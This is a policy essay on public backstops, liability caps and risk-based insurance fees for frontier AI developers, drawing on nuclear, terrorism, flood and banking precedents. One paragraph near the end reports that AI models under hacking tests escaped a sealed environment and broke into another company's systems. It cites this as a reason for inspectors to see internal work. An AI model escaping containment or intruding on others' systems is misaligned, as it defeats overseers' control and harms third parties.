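### Public stakes and hidden exposure in 2026

By June 2026 the debate had shifted to public ownership of AI companies. The administration had already acquired shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, often in return for federal money that originally came without that condition (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). President Trump said he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in leading AI firms. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that a public fund take 50 percent of their voting shares, and Altman floated 5 percent, Tom's Hardware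 reported. Sacks, who had by then left his post, warned against nationalisation (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, 2026). Fortune (2026) argued that buying into companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year would itself be a bailout.

A public stake in AI developers could make an implicit backstop fairer, because taxpayers would share the profits of companies they might later have to save. It would also make a government's refusal to rescue those companies less believable. A government that owned part of a developer would lose money if victims' claims bankrupted it, and might be tempted to protect the company from those claims.

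The public may be exposed to some losses on AI debt without any decision by Congress. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that private credit firms own many AI-related assets and that their parent companies often own life insurers, which hold some of the riskier loans. If one of those insurers failed, state guaranty funds would pay its policyholders up to legal limits. Other insurers finance these funds, but many states let them subtract the cost from their taxes. The money would protect people with life insurance and annuities but would not compensate anyone injured by an AI system.

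Opponents of a rescue want politicians to refuse one now, while refusing is easy. In November 2026 the Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), urged Democrats to reject public money for the industry's financial troubles under any circumstances. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that the party could build a lasting majority by doing so. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, also use "bailout" for favours to the industry in a bill on construction permits. Campaigns like these make a rescue politically riskier. But they oppose money for AI companies and their investors, so a politician who pledged to refuse a bailout could still vote for a fund for victims.

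### Whether investors already expect a rescue

Lenders' behaviour would be better evidence than anything executives or officials have said. Lenders charge extra interest to cover the chance of default. If d is the yearly chance that a developer defaults, l the share of the loan the lender would then lose, and g the chance that the government would step in and repay it, the extra interest must be at least:

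d × l × (1 − g)

With a 4 percent chance of default and a 75 percent loss, lenders need 3 percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss. If they see an even chance of a rescue, they need only 1.5. An outsider who saw 1.5 points could not tell whether lenders saw an even chance of a rescue or expected no rescue but thought default half as likely.

One way to tell whether investors expect a rescue is to look at bond yields when the chance of a rescue changes but the business does not. Oracle and CoreWeave, which build data centres that OpenAI uses, have bonds that trade every day. The White House ruled out federal support in November 2025. If investors had been counting on that support, the yields on those bonds should have risen relative to similar companies' yields. A single week's prices would be weak evidence, though, because doubts about AI spending were growing at the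 same time.

A second test compares the cost of protection against one company's collapse with the cost of protection against the whole industry's. The economists Bryan Kelly, Hanno Lustig and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh found that during the 2007–2009 crisis, options that paid out if the whole financial sector crashed were surprisingly cheap compared with options on individual banks. They attributed this to investors expecting the government to protect the sector as a whole but not individual banks. The same pattern in AI shares would suggest that investors believed Sacks that the government would let one developer fail, but doubted that it would let five fail.

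If developers bought little insurance, that would be weak evidence that they expected a government rescue, since a developer that couldn't pay for the damage it caused has little reason to insure against it. Catastrophe bonds, which Reti and Weil propose that developers issue, would be more informative because their buyers would lose money even if the government saved the company. If those buyers demanded a high return for the risk of a disaster that would also bankrupt the developer, while its ordinary lenders charged almost nothing extra for the same risk, the lenders would most likely be expecting someone else to repay them.

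## Whether a backstop would make developers take more risk

A formal government backstop could create moral hazard by giving developers less reason to be careful, though this depends more on its terms than its size. Compensating victims usually doesn't weaken the incentives of a developer that already couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Limiting what the developer owes weakens them, and so does free protection for the customers, lenders or insurers who would otherwise charge the developer for the danger. For example, lenders who expect the government to repay them have little reason to ask how dangerous a developer's work is. Terrorism insurance, nuclear power and banking offer evidence of these effects, though little of it concerns accidents.

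### What a precaution is worth to the developer

Suppose the $100 billion accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and the developer at fault could pay $20 billion. The developer could cut the chance to 0.5 percent by spending $150 million a year on a precaution, such as longer testing before each release. That would save society an average of $500 million a year, so the precaution is well worth the money. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so it would save an average of only $100 million a year. If it looked only at its own costs, it would skip the precaution even with no backstop.

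A public promise to pay victims the other $80 billion leaves this choice unchanged, because the developer still loses $20 billion if the accident happens. A liability cap makes the choice worse. If the law capped liability at $5 billion, the precaution would save the developer only $25 million a year, so the developer would also reject precautions costing between $25 million and $100 million that it would have bought without the cap.

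A fee that reflects risk can restore the developer's incentive to take precautions. If the government charged the developer the average cost of the $80 billion layer, the fee would be $800 million a year without the precaution and $400 million with it. Including the $100 million a year the developer would save anyway, the precaution would save it $500 million a year, the same amount it saves society. A flat fee of $800 million would not have this effect, since the developer would pay the same however careful it was.

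| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving | Does it buy the $150 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $100 million | No |
| Public pays the other $80 billion, free of charge | $100 million | No |
| Public pays the other $80 billion, for a flat fee | $100 million | No |
| Liability capped at $5 billion | $25 million | No |
| Public pays the other $80 billion, for a fee that tracks risk | $500 million | Yes |

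In general, the developer's yearly saving is:

d × (M + f × (H − M))

Here d is the cut in the yearly chance of an accident, H is the harm, M is the most the developer can be made to pay, and f is the share of any change in the public's risk that the fee reflects. With d at 0.5 percent, the $150 million precaution pays for itself once the amount in the outer brackets reaches $30 billion. The developer can already be made to pay $20 billion, so a fee that reflected one-eighth of the change in risk would be enough. So would another $10 billion of compulsory private insurance, if the insurer cut its premium in line with the risk.

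A rough fee could therefore lead to the right choice, which matters because nobody can estimate such a rare risk precisely. It would not do so for every precaution. One that cost $450 million a year would still be worth the cost to society, but the developer would take it only if the fee reflected at least seven-eighths of the change.

There is good evidence that firms take less care when they cannot pay for the harm they might do, which is the model's starting point. Trout reports that studies of environmental liability strongly support this, and cites Judson Boomhower's study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce the problem.

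A cap also weakens the incentive to contain an accident that has already begun. Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) that a reactor operator whose accident has passed the cap owes nothing more if the damage grows. With a $5 billion cap, a developer whose model had already done $5 billion of harm would lose revenue by shutting the model down and save nothing in damages. Without a cap, it could owe another $15 billion if the harm continued.

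### When the victims are customers

Paying victims leaves the developer's choice unchanged only if they are bystanders who had no dealings with the developer. Customers can refuse to buy a dangerous product or insist on a lower price, but they have less reason to if they expect to be compensated. Trout's review of economic theory finds that liability matters less for accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, because the market already gives the firm some reason to be careful.

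Suppose the businesses that use the model would suffer half of the unpaid $80 billion. The precaution would then be worth $200 million a year to them. If they could check that it was in place and paid more for the model accordingly, the developer would gain $300 million a year from spending $150 million, so it would take the precaution without any public scheme. A free backstop that covered those businesses in full would remove their reason to pay more, and the developer would drop the precaution.

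This loss depends on how well customers can judge a product's safety. Trout notes that care falls further below the best level as this becomes harder, and a hospital that buys access to a model can't easily tell how thoroughly the developer tested it. Large buyers can demand audits, however, and a backstop should not give them a reason to stop. In the example, business customers who bore a quarter of their losses would pay $50 million a year more for the safer model, just enough to cover the cost of the precaution. The public could still compensate bystanders in full.

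### What the owners lose if the company fails

The $20 billion in the example is only what creditors could collect. Trout discusses work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a bankrupt company also lose the profits it would have earned later. If those profits were worth $10 billion, the developer's owners would have $30 billion at stake and the precaution would just pay for itself. Compensating victims would not weaken this motive.

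The wish to survive can also make a company less careful. If a developer is short of cash, or expects to lose its customers to whichever rival releases a better model first, delay may threaten it more than an accident does. Suppose its future profits are worth $50 billion. The precaution now protects $70 billion, and that protection is worth $350 million a year to the owners. But if the money and time it takes raised the chance of losing those future profits to a rival by more than 0.4 percentage points a year, the owners would do better to skip the precaution.

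In Evans and Gilpatric's model, companies whose main danger is commercial failure take even less care than companies that merely cannot pay for accidents. Trout cites studies, including one of airlines, that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low profit margins. The link could have other causes, such as difficulty borrowing for safety improvements.

Trout thinks frontier AI has several of these problems, including an "existential" race for market share and overconfident founders. If the founders believed the accident was ten times less likely than it was, they would value the precaution at a tenth of its worth and would buy it only if they had $300 billion at stake. A fee would help because it would be based on someone else's estimate of the risk. But a fee of $800 million a year would drain cash from a company that was already struggling to keep up. A risk-based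 fee is therefore likely to work better on developers with secure revenue than on those falling behind.

### Cheaper money, weaker inspection and lobbying

Lawmakers can most simply avoid the harm done by a cap by not setting one and giving any help to the industry separately. The economist Anthony Heyes argued in the magazine Regulation (2002) that if the government wanted to favour nuclear power, it should give the industry cash, which would leave its incentive to operate safely intact.

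Even without a cap, protection can lead to more of the dangerous activity. A developer might test each model as carefully as before and still release twice as many. In 1994 a vice-president of New Brunswick Power, a Canadian utility, called the country's cap on nuclear liability "a prerequisite" for its decision to build the Point Lepreau station, according to Heyes and Liston-Heyes. Dick Cheney, when he was American vice-president, said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants unless Congress renewed Price-Anderson. Both men had an interest in keeping the protection, but an industry that says it would not have built without a cap at least concedes that the cap led to more building.

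A backstop would increase AI development by reassuring people whose fears had held it back. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $600 million a year and do an average of $1 billion of harm. The developer would bear only $200 million of that harm, so it would want to go ahead. If nervous customers and lenders demanded another $500 million in lower prices and higher interest, it would abandon the model. A free backstop that reassured them would revive the project. An $800 million fee on each model would stop it again, even if the fee took no account of precautions. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a fee on each training run, which would work in this way, whereas a flat yearly charge per company would not discourage a second or third model.

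More activity may also be good for society if a model benefits people who never pay for it. Heyes accepts that one market failure can offset another, but argues that whoever proposes the subsidy should have to prove the case.

Insurers might also inspect less. Suppose an insurer has sold a developer a $10 billion policy, and that inspecting the developer's safeguards would cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a full claim by half a percentage point. Inspecting would reduce the insurer's expected claims by $50 million a year, so it would be worth doing. If the government reimbursed 80 percent of any claim without charging a premium, the reduction would be worth only $10 million to the insurer, which would stop inspecting. Inspection would be worthwhile again if the insurer had to bear more than $4 billion of a full claim itself, or if the government charged a reinsurance premium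 that fell when the insurer could show that its inspections had lowered the risk.

Finally, firms lobby to keep whatever protection they have. Congress first expected Price-Anderson to last ten years and TRIA to last three, and it has kept renewing both. As safeguards for an AI programme, Trout suggests an expiry date and a gradual shift of risk to private firms. The gradual shift has the better record, since neither programme has ended on its expiry date but the federal indemnity for large reactors did shrink to nothing. Under an AI law, the amount developers must pay before public money begins could rise every year unless Congress voted otherwise. Lobbyists would then have to win a vote to stop an increase, whereas they would only have to prevent a vote if each increase needed Congress's approval.

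### Terrorism insurers took on more concentrated risks

*The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) compares the terrorism cover that insurers sold to hundreds of US firms with the ordinary property cover they sold. The government reinsured the terrorism cover free of charge, but not the property cover. Insurers spread their terrorism risks much less widely than their property risks, which Michel-Kerjan and Raschky interpret as "tentative evidence" of moral hazard. Nine rich countries had public terrorism insurance schemes at the time, but the data come only from the United States.

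*Corporate Demand for Insurance*, an earlier paper by Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2010), uses the insurance broker Marsh's records of 1,808 large companies' policies in 2007, of which 1,064 included terrorism cover. For 421 of these companies, the economists could match the policy to one of 15 insurers. They then compared the size of each policy with the total premiums the insurer collected in that line of business. In property insurance, policies that took up more of the insurer's portfolio cost more per dollar of cover, as expected if insurers worry about concentration. They found no such pattern in terrorism insurance.

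Free reinsurance is one explanation. The economists also suggest that because TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to every commercial customer, they are less free to turn down customers who would unbalance their portfolios. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations. Terrorism risk is also naturally concentrated in a few city centres, unlike the risk of fires or burst pipes.

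Other evidence suggests that the losses insurers keep still make them careful. According to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance*, insurers told the auditors that under TRIA they limited the property cover they sold in parts of cities at high risk of attack, because of the losses they would have to pay themselves. A modest charge for the public reinsurance would probably not have driven customers away. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent price rise would lead large firms to buy only about 2.4 percent less terrorism cover, though their data can't support an estimate for a fee that doubled the price.

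These data do not show that the owners of insured buildings neglected security. They apply most directly to insurers that would sell AI cover to ordinary businesses. Such an insurer could easily sell most of its policies to customers that depend on the same model, and free reinsurance would give it less reason to notice. The data have no bearing on how carefully the model's developer tested it.

### What the nuclear cap was worth

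Economists have tried to measure how much Price-Anderson's liability cap saves reactor owners by estimating what insurance above the cap would cost. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) started with what owners paid for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve through these two points to give the chance of an accident of any size, and used it to price the damage above the cap.

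Others have since reached much lower figures. In the table, the cap was $560 million before 1982, and the 1988 amendments raised it to about $7 billion.

| Estimate | Method | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Curve fitted to premiums and a worst case | $60 million before 1982, $22 million after 1988 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same method, with the insurance terms corrected | $13.3 million before 1982, $2.3 million after 1988 |
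| Congressional Budget Office | Engineers' estimates of accidents and damage | $600,000 with a cap of about $10 billion |

The first two rows differ because Dubin and Rothwell misread the $160 million policy. They treated it as if it paid only for accidents costing less than that, but it paid the first $160 million of any accident, as Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) pointed out in a comment published under the same title. The premium therefore bought more cover than Dubin and Rothwell thought, which implies that insurers considered accidents less likely.

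The corrected method is still very sensitive to its assumptions. Heyes and Liston-Heyes also applied it to a reactor at Darlington, Ontario, whose owner paid C$125,000 a year to insure liability capped at C$75 million. Across ten combinations of expert assumptions, the yearly subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million. Making the worst accident ten times more likely no more than doubled the subsidy, while raising its damage from $1 billion to $100 billion multiplied the subsidy by at least 150.

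Heyes later called the American estimates, including his own, "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that insurers know the true odds and set premiums accordingly, but he thinks nobody knows those odds. Inferring the danger of frontier AI from the price of a $300 million policy would have the same problem, with a much shorter record to work from.

The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, estimated the subsidy without using premiums. It took the chance of a fatal accident from an NRC study of a plant in Virginia and the damage from an Energy Department study of a plant near Philadelphia. It put the subsidy at less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new reactor, and found that even a tenfold error would raise that cost by only about 1 percent. Its published figures are inconsistent, however. The $500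 billion accident it describes, happening three times in 100 million years, would cost an average of $15,000 a year, not the estimated $600,000. Either smaller accidents account for nearly all of the estimate or one of the numbers is wrong. The agency warned against treating the result as precise.

All three estimates predate the Fukushima accident. The Congressional Budget Office assumed a larger loss than that accident caused, so Fukushima is mainly a reason to doubt the office's assumed probability.

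The economists also disagree about what would happen without the cap. Each estimate in the table assumes that owners would otherwise buy insurance for the full damage. Geoffrey Rothwell, who produced the original estimate with Jeffrey Dubin, later concluded that the Act gave "no direct subsidy", according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. He argued that without the Act, owners would insure what they could and go bankrupt if damages exceeded the value of the firm. On that reasoning, a cap subsidises only a company that could pay more than the cap.

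Even a reliable figure for the subsidy would not show how many accidents it causes. In a Canadian court case in the 1990s, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the risk of an accident was higher when operators were liable for only a few cents of each dollar of damage. Asked how much higher, he said he did not believe a precise estimate was possible. He also cited an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro as evidence that even regulated operators had discretion over safety and took its cost into account.

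The nuclear record is only a partial guide to AI. A cap would probably reduce care more among AI developers than among reactor operators, who risked losing their plant and their licence. The subsidy may also be much larger. In the example, which uses an invented 1 percent chance, free public cover for the $80 billion layer would be worth $800 million a year to whoever would otherwise have to buy it. That is about 350 times the corrected estimate for a reactor after 1988.

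### What guarantees did to banks

Banks provide better evidence of changed behaviour, because governments have given and withdrawn guarantees while researchers could observe thousands of loans. German savings banks lost their state guarantees after a legal challenge was settled in 2001. Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler found that these banks then cut off their riskiest borrowers, while similar banks that had never had the guarantee did not. The savings banks' borrowing costs also rose when the government announced the change, which suggests lenders had been relying on the guarantee.

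Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter studied German banks between 1995 and 2006. To isolate the effect of expecting a rescue, they used regional politics, which affected a bank's chance of being rescued but not the riskiness of its business. An increase of two standard deviations in that expectation raised a bank's chance of getting into serious trouble from 6.6 percent to 9.4 percent.

Across banks in many rich countries, however, Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel found that the unprotected competitors of protected banks took more risk, but found no sign that the protected banks themselves did, unless the state owned them. A protected bank can borrow cheaply and squeeze its rivals' profits, which leaves the rivals with less to lose. The protected bank also has a more valuable business to preserve, which may offset some of its moral hazard.

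Because these guarantees kept banks alive or repaid their lenders, the bank evidence is a stronger warning against rescuing AI developers than against compensating the people they injure. It is also a reason for lawmakers to be careful about who can join the scheme. If it covered only the largest developers and customers preferred them for that reason, smaller rivals would have less to lose and might take more risks to catch up.

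A study by Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found that American banks that received federal rescue money after 2008 moved into riskier loans and securities within the same regulatory categories. Their capital ratios improved, so they looked safer to regulators, but their risk of default rose. An AI developer whose fee depended only on computing power could similarly keep its training runs small while giving the resulting models more freedom to act without supervision.

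## What the flood insurance programme shows about underpricing

A fee that tracked risk would give AI developers a reason to take precautions, but only if the government were willing to charge it. The National Flood Insurance Program, which the American government has run since 1968, has often charged too little. In December 2022 two-thirds of its policies were priced below the risk they covered. The programme now owes the Treasury $22.5 billion, even though Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017.

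### Who sells the cover and who sets the price

Congress took on flood risk because private insurers could not cover it profitably. According to GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2023), insurers knew too little about the risk to price it, and floods could cause catastrophic losses. AI insurers face both problems today. Congress also wanted property owners to pay in advance for some of the help taxpayers gave them after floods, so the programme was partly a response to charity hazard.

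The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the programme. Private companies sell about 88 percent of the policies and handle the claims, but the government bears all the risk. Many customers may not realise that the government is their insurer. A household can buy up to $250,000 of cover for a house and $100,000 for its contents. A town must adopt FEMA's flood map and minimum building standards before its residents can buy a policy. Owners with federally backed mortgages must have flood cover if the map shows at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year.

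FEMA calculates the premiums, but Congress decides how closely they can reflect the risk. Congress has told FEMA to keep the cover affordable and the programme solvent, and these goals conflict. FEMA can refuse to insure a building only if the building breaks local floodplain rules, so it cannot turn away a house just because it floods every few years. Congress's limits on premiums also prevent FEMA from charging the owner the full cost.

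### Old buildings and old maps

Congress created the largest discounts as a compromise for the many owners whose buildings already stood on floodplains when FEMA drew their community's first map. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025) explains that these owners would then pay something towards their own recovery instead of relying entirely on disaster aid. About 15 percent of policies still had this discount in October 2023.

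When a new flood map put a house in a more dangerous zone, FEMA let the owner keep the old, lower rate. This practice, called grandfathering, covered another 15 percent of policies. FEMA tries to recover the cost by charging other customers more, but it may not recover all of it. Some rural maps date from the 1980s, and a new one takes three to five years or longer, partly because communities and owners can appeal. FEMA's old pricing method also ignored flooding caused by heavy rain.

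In 2012 Congress voted to phase out both discounts, and to end the discount for older buildings immediately when a home was sold. In 2014 it reversed much of that reform. It restored grandfathering, slowed premium increases for most main homes and added a discount for houses that a revised map moved into a high-risk zone.

### Twenty years of borrowing

Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the programme had never owed much more than $900 million. The table gives rounded figures for fiscal years, which end in September, from the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026).

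| Fiscal year | Main cause | Change in debt | Debt at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Katrina and other 2005 hurricanes | $16.6 billion borrowed | $16.9 billion |
| 2013 | Hurricane Sandy | $6.3 billion borrowed | $24.0 billion |
| 2017 | Floods in 2016 and Hurricane Harvey | $7.4 billion borrowed | $30.4 billion |
| 2018 | Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria | $16 billion cancelled, $6.1 billion borrowed | $20.5 billion |
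| 2025 | Further claims | $2 billion borrowed | $22.5 billion |

The debt reached its legal limit in September 2017, and Congress cancelled $16 billion of it the next month so that the programme could keep paying claims. The programme can now borrow another $7.9 billion, less than it borrowed for the 2017 hurricanes.

A flood programme that charged the right price could still have borrowed after Katrina, as the 1968 law allowed, so the borrowing alone is not evidence of underpricing. But a correctly priced programme could have paid the money back. Since 2005 the flood programme has repaid $2.8 billion of what it borrowed and paid $6.2 billion in interest. GAO attributes the debt largely to the discounts that Congress required, and thinks FEMA will probably never repay it on the present terms. To repay it in 30 years, FEMA would have to add about 60 percent to every customer's bill in the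 first year, which would lead some to drop their insurance.

FEMA pays about $619 million a year in interest, equal to 13 percent of policyholders' payments. The bill almost doubled when FEMA had to refinance $6.6 billion of loans at 4.75 percent instead of 0.125 percent. Another $11.9 billion of loans, at rates below 2.4 percent, will mature late in 2027. If FEMA refinanced those at 4.75 percent too, its annual interest would rise by nearly $300 million.

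### Correcting the price at 18 percent a year

FEMA introduced a new pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0, in October 2021 and applied it fully by April 2023. It prices each property on its own features and counts more kinds of flood, including those from heavy rain. Premiums fell immediately for about 19 percent of policyholders, because FEMA had been overcharging them. Most of the others were paying too little. In December 2022 the median premium was $689, and GAO calculated that it would have to reach $1,288 to match the risk.

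Congress limits yearly increases to 18 percent for most homes and 25 percent for some other properties, such as second homes and businesses. If P is the present premium and F is the full price, the number of years a homeowner needs to reach the full price is:

ln(F ÷ P) ÷ ln(1.18)

A household that paid $689 for cover with a full price of $1,288 would reach the full price after four increases. A household that paid a quarter of the full price would need nine increases, or 12 if the full price rose by 5 percent a year. GAO estimated that 95 percent of policies would reach the full price by 2037. By then the discounts would have cost the programme about $27 billion, more than its current debt.

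The limit is also poorly targeted, because it benefits owners who could afford the full price, and its value to poorer owners shrinks every year as premiums rise. GAO would replace it with payments, recorded in the federal budget, to households that cannot afford their premiums. The budget does not currently show the cost of the discounts, so Congress sees it only when a storm forces the programme to borrow. *Flood Risk Mitigation* (Cackley, 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that Congress had not adopted the idea by February 2026.

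The number of policies has fallen slightly, from about 4.65 million in March 2025 to 4.55 million in May 2026. Higher prices may have driven customers away, as GAO feared. *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the programme could not sell or renew policies during the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, which may also have contributed to the fall. Private insurers, which had about 643,000 flood policies in May 2026, may have taken some customers too.

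Low prices did not lead to wide coverage. According to Insurance Business' *Flood insurance is vanishing where the water is rising fastest* (2026), the country has over three times as many properties at severe risk of flooding as it has federal flood policies. The shortfall is largest in poorer places away from the coast, where FEMA's maps do not show the danger.

### Houses that flood again and again

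Cackley reports that only about 2.5 percent of policies cover houses that have had repeated flood claims and have not been raised, moved or floodproofed. By December 2021, properties with at least two losses had received 48 percent of all the programme's claims payments. That share probably includes payments to houses that have since left the programme, so today's risk may be less concentrated than the two figures suggest.

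FEMA can pay to demolish, raise or protect such houses, but it did so for only about 13,000 between 1989 and 2025. The number still unprotected, including those without insurance, rose from about 131,000 in 2009 to 227,000 in 2026. A buyout usually takes at least two or three years and requires an owner who is willing to sell.

Underpricing flood insurance can increase dangerous activity without making anyone less careful. An owner who claims repeatedly may be taking every sensible precaution in a house that is too prone to flooding to live in, and a cheap premium removes a reason to leave.

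Surveys of households support this distinction. Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*, applied four statistical models to data from Germany and the United States and found no moral hazard: people who bought insurance did not prepare less for disasters. They may be more cautious than people who don't buy it. Wharton's *Characteristics of Insurance Purchasers* (2017) links demand for flood insurance to valuing preparedness and wanting peace of mind.

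A comparison at a single point in time could miss a gradual decline in the care households take, so Hudson and Berghäuser (2023), in *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures*, followed German households for almost four years after a flood in 2013. They found no overall sign of moral hazard, although only 227 of the original 1,652 households answered all three surveys. They also describe economic experiments in which moral hazard appeared when deductibles were low and damage was likely, but not when deductibles were high.

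These findings are good evidence that not every insured person becomes careless, but they apply poorly to AI developers. A flooded family loses its home for months and may lose belongings that no policy can replace, whereas an AI accident mostly harms people other than the developer. The German findings also come from a private market in which insurers generally charge more for higher risks and often refuse to cover houses that flood at least once every ten years.

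The Wharton brief contains evidence of charity hazard, since households that had received federal disaster aid were less likely to have insurance. It also found much lower demand among low-income homeowners, some of whom may also have received aid, so aid may not fully explain the difference.

Hudson and colleagues did find signs of adverse selection, in which the people at greatest risk are the most likely to buy cover. In May 2026, a council that the president set up to review FEMA recommended moving flood policies to private insurers, which could make this worse. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) warns that insurers would choose the safer houses and leave the programme with the rest. A voluntary AI pool that charged every developer the same fee would have the same problem, because the safest members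 would gain most by leaving, which compulsory membership would prevent.

### Which mistakes an AI pool would repeat

Stetler cites flood cover as one precedent for his three-tier scheme. It is a useful example of mistakes to avoid, because three of the five causes of its underpricing would recur in an AI pool.

Political resistance would recur with AI. Representative Troy Carter of Louisiana, where many owners face steep increases in flood premiums, complained that FEMA had abandoned its "mandate to provide affordable flood insurance" (The Advocate's *Louisiana lawmakers pan GAO report on FEMA flood insurance pricing*). AI developers would object to a large new charge, and Congress might phase it in. Suppose a developer's full-risk fee was $800 million a year, as in the earlier example, but Congress started it at $80 million and capped increases at 18 percent a year. The developer would pay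 too little for 14 years. If the risk from its models grew by more than 18 percent a year, the fee would never catch up. Charging the full fee from the first day and requiring Congress to appropriate money for any discount, as GAO recommends for floods, would guard against this.

An expiry date would be a weaker safeguard, as it has been for nuclear and terrorism cover. Congress has passed 36 short-term extensions of the flood programme since 2017 without thoroughly reforming it, and the programme's current authority expires on 12 December 2026.

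Poor data would be a greater problem for AI than for floods. FEMA has decades of claims to study, yet estimates of the programme's yearly shortfall range from the Congressional Budget Office's $0.7 billion in 2017 to GAO's $2.7 billion for 2023. Nobody has such a record of AI catastrophes, so developers could argue for the lowest plausible estimate. The government could set the first fees above its best estimate of the risk and credit the excess to developers if later evidence showed that the risk was lower. If it set them too low, it would have to recover the difference later from companies that might have failed.

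**Lobbying over the price** would probably be stronger in an AI pool than in the flood programme. Estate agents and insurers already lobby Congress over flood insurance, but the typical homeowner has only about $600 a year at stake, the gap between the median premium and the median full price. A developer whose $800 million annual fee was halved would save $400 million a year, at a cost of about $3 to each American household. The developer would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, and few taxpayers would notice the cost. An independent agency should therefore set the fee by a published formula, and developers should have to make their objections in public.

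A pool that covered only a few frontier developers would not have millions of voters as customers, so higher fees would not arrive in household bills just before an election. If the scheme instead sold subsidised cover directly to every business that used AI, shops and clinics in every congressional district would want to keep it cheap. Charging the developers, who could pass on the cost in their prices, would avoid that political pressure.

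An AI pool would have no equivalent of the public flood map. Homeowners can look up their official flood zone, argue that it is wrong and ask a member of Congress for help, and such appeals slow the correction of old maps. AI developers would have no local boundaries to dispute. But a flood map also lets outsiders see when a price makes no sense, whereas only the agency and the developer might know how an AI fee was set. GAO has recommended that FEMA publish a yearly report on whether its premiums match the risk. An AI pool should publish a similar report from its first year, listing each developer's estimated risk beside the fee it paid.

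## Whether safety conditions and risk-based premiums can be enforced

Supporters of a backstop say that, in return for covering the largest losses, the government could require AI developers to meet safety standards to qualify, admit inspectors and pay higher premiums for more dangerous models. American agencies have made similar arrangements with reactor owners, banks and rocket companies. The conditions have worked best where inspectors watched a small industry and could stop a company from operating. Frontier AI is a small industry, but no American agency licenses its developers.

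### What the state could demand

To enter the scheme, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, test whether they could help someone build a weapon, and show that it can shut them down. Outside auditors would check these claims, and the agency running the scheme could inspect records and test the models itself.

Inspectors would need access to AI companies' internal work. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their safety guardrails switched off. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Inspections limited to models on sale would have missed this danger.

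The agency could also base a developer's premium and retention on what the inspectors found. A higher retention gives a developer with poor results more to lose only if it can pay. If the agency raised the retention of the developer in the $100 billion example from $20 billion to $30 billion, the developer could still pay only $20 billion, and the scheme would be $10 billion short. The agency would have to make it buy insurance or put cash in a trust for the difference.

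Expelling a careless developer from the program is the least credible penalty, because an accident would then leave victims with $80 billion of unpaid losses and the government would probably feel obliged to help them. Penalties are more credible if they affect a developer's right to train or release models, or cost it money before anything goes wrong. The draft Great American AI Act would fine large frontier developers up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. Faced with that fine, a developer would take the $150 million precaution in the earlier example if it thought inspectors had more than a 41 percent chance of noticing the violation.

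### Paying victims before pursuing the developer

Private insurers often enforce their conditions by refusing claims. A warehouse owner who disconnects his sprinklers and is then refused a fire claim bears most of the loss himself. But if a public scheme refused to pay because a developer had lied to its auditors, the people injured by the developer's model would bear the loss, although they had no way of knowing about the lie.

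When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) pays insured depositors even if the bank's managers broke the rules. It then recovers what it can from the bank's assets and may sue the directors. An AI scheme could likewise pay victims at once and then claim the money back from a developer that had broken the scheme's conditions.

Recovery would deter only developers with money left to pay. The developer in the example would have lost its whole $20 billion before the government tried to recover the $80 billion it had paid. Recovery could deter a company able to pay the full $100 billion, as Google's parent probably could. For poorer developers, lawmakers could penalize executives directly, for instance by requiring companies to hold back part of their pay for several years and cancel it if they had signed false safety reports.

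### Reactors, banks and rockets

American Nuclear Insurers, the reactor owners' insurance pool, employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants regularly. They give each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its base premium. Trout reports that the factor tends to agree with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

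This is good evidence that an insurer can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, but weaker evidence that the surcharge makes plants safer. A large reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns enough to pay the average yearly premium of $1.5 million in less than two days, so owners probably worry more about inspectors who can close the plant than about the surcharge.

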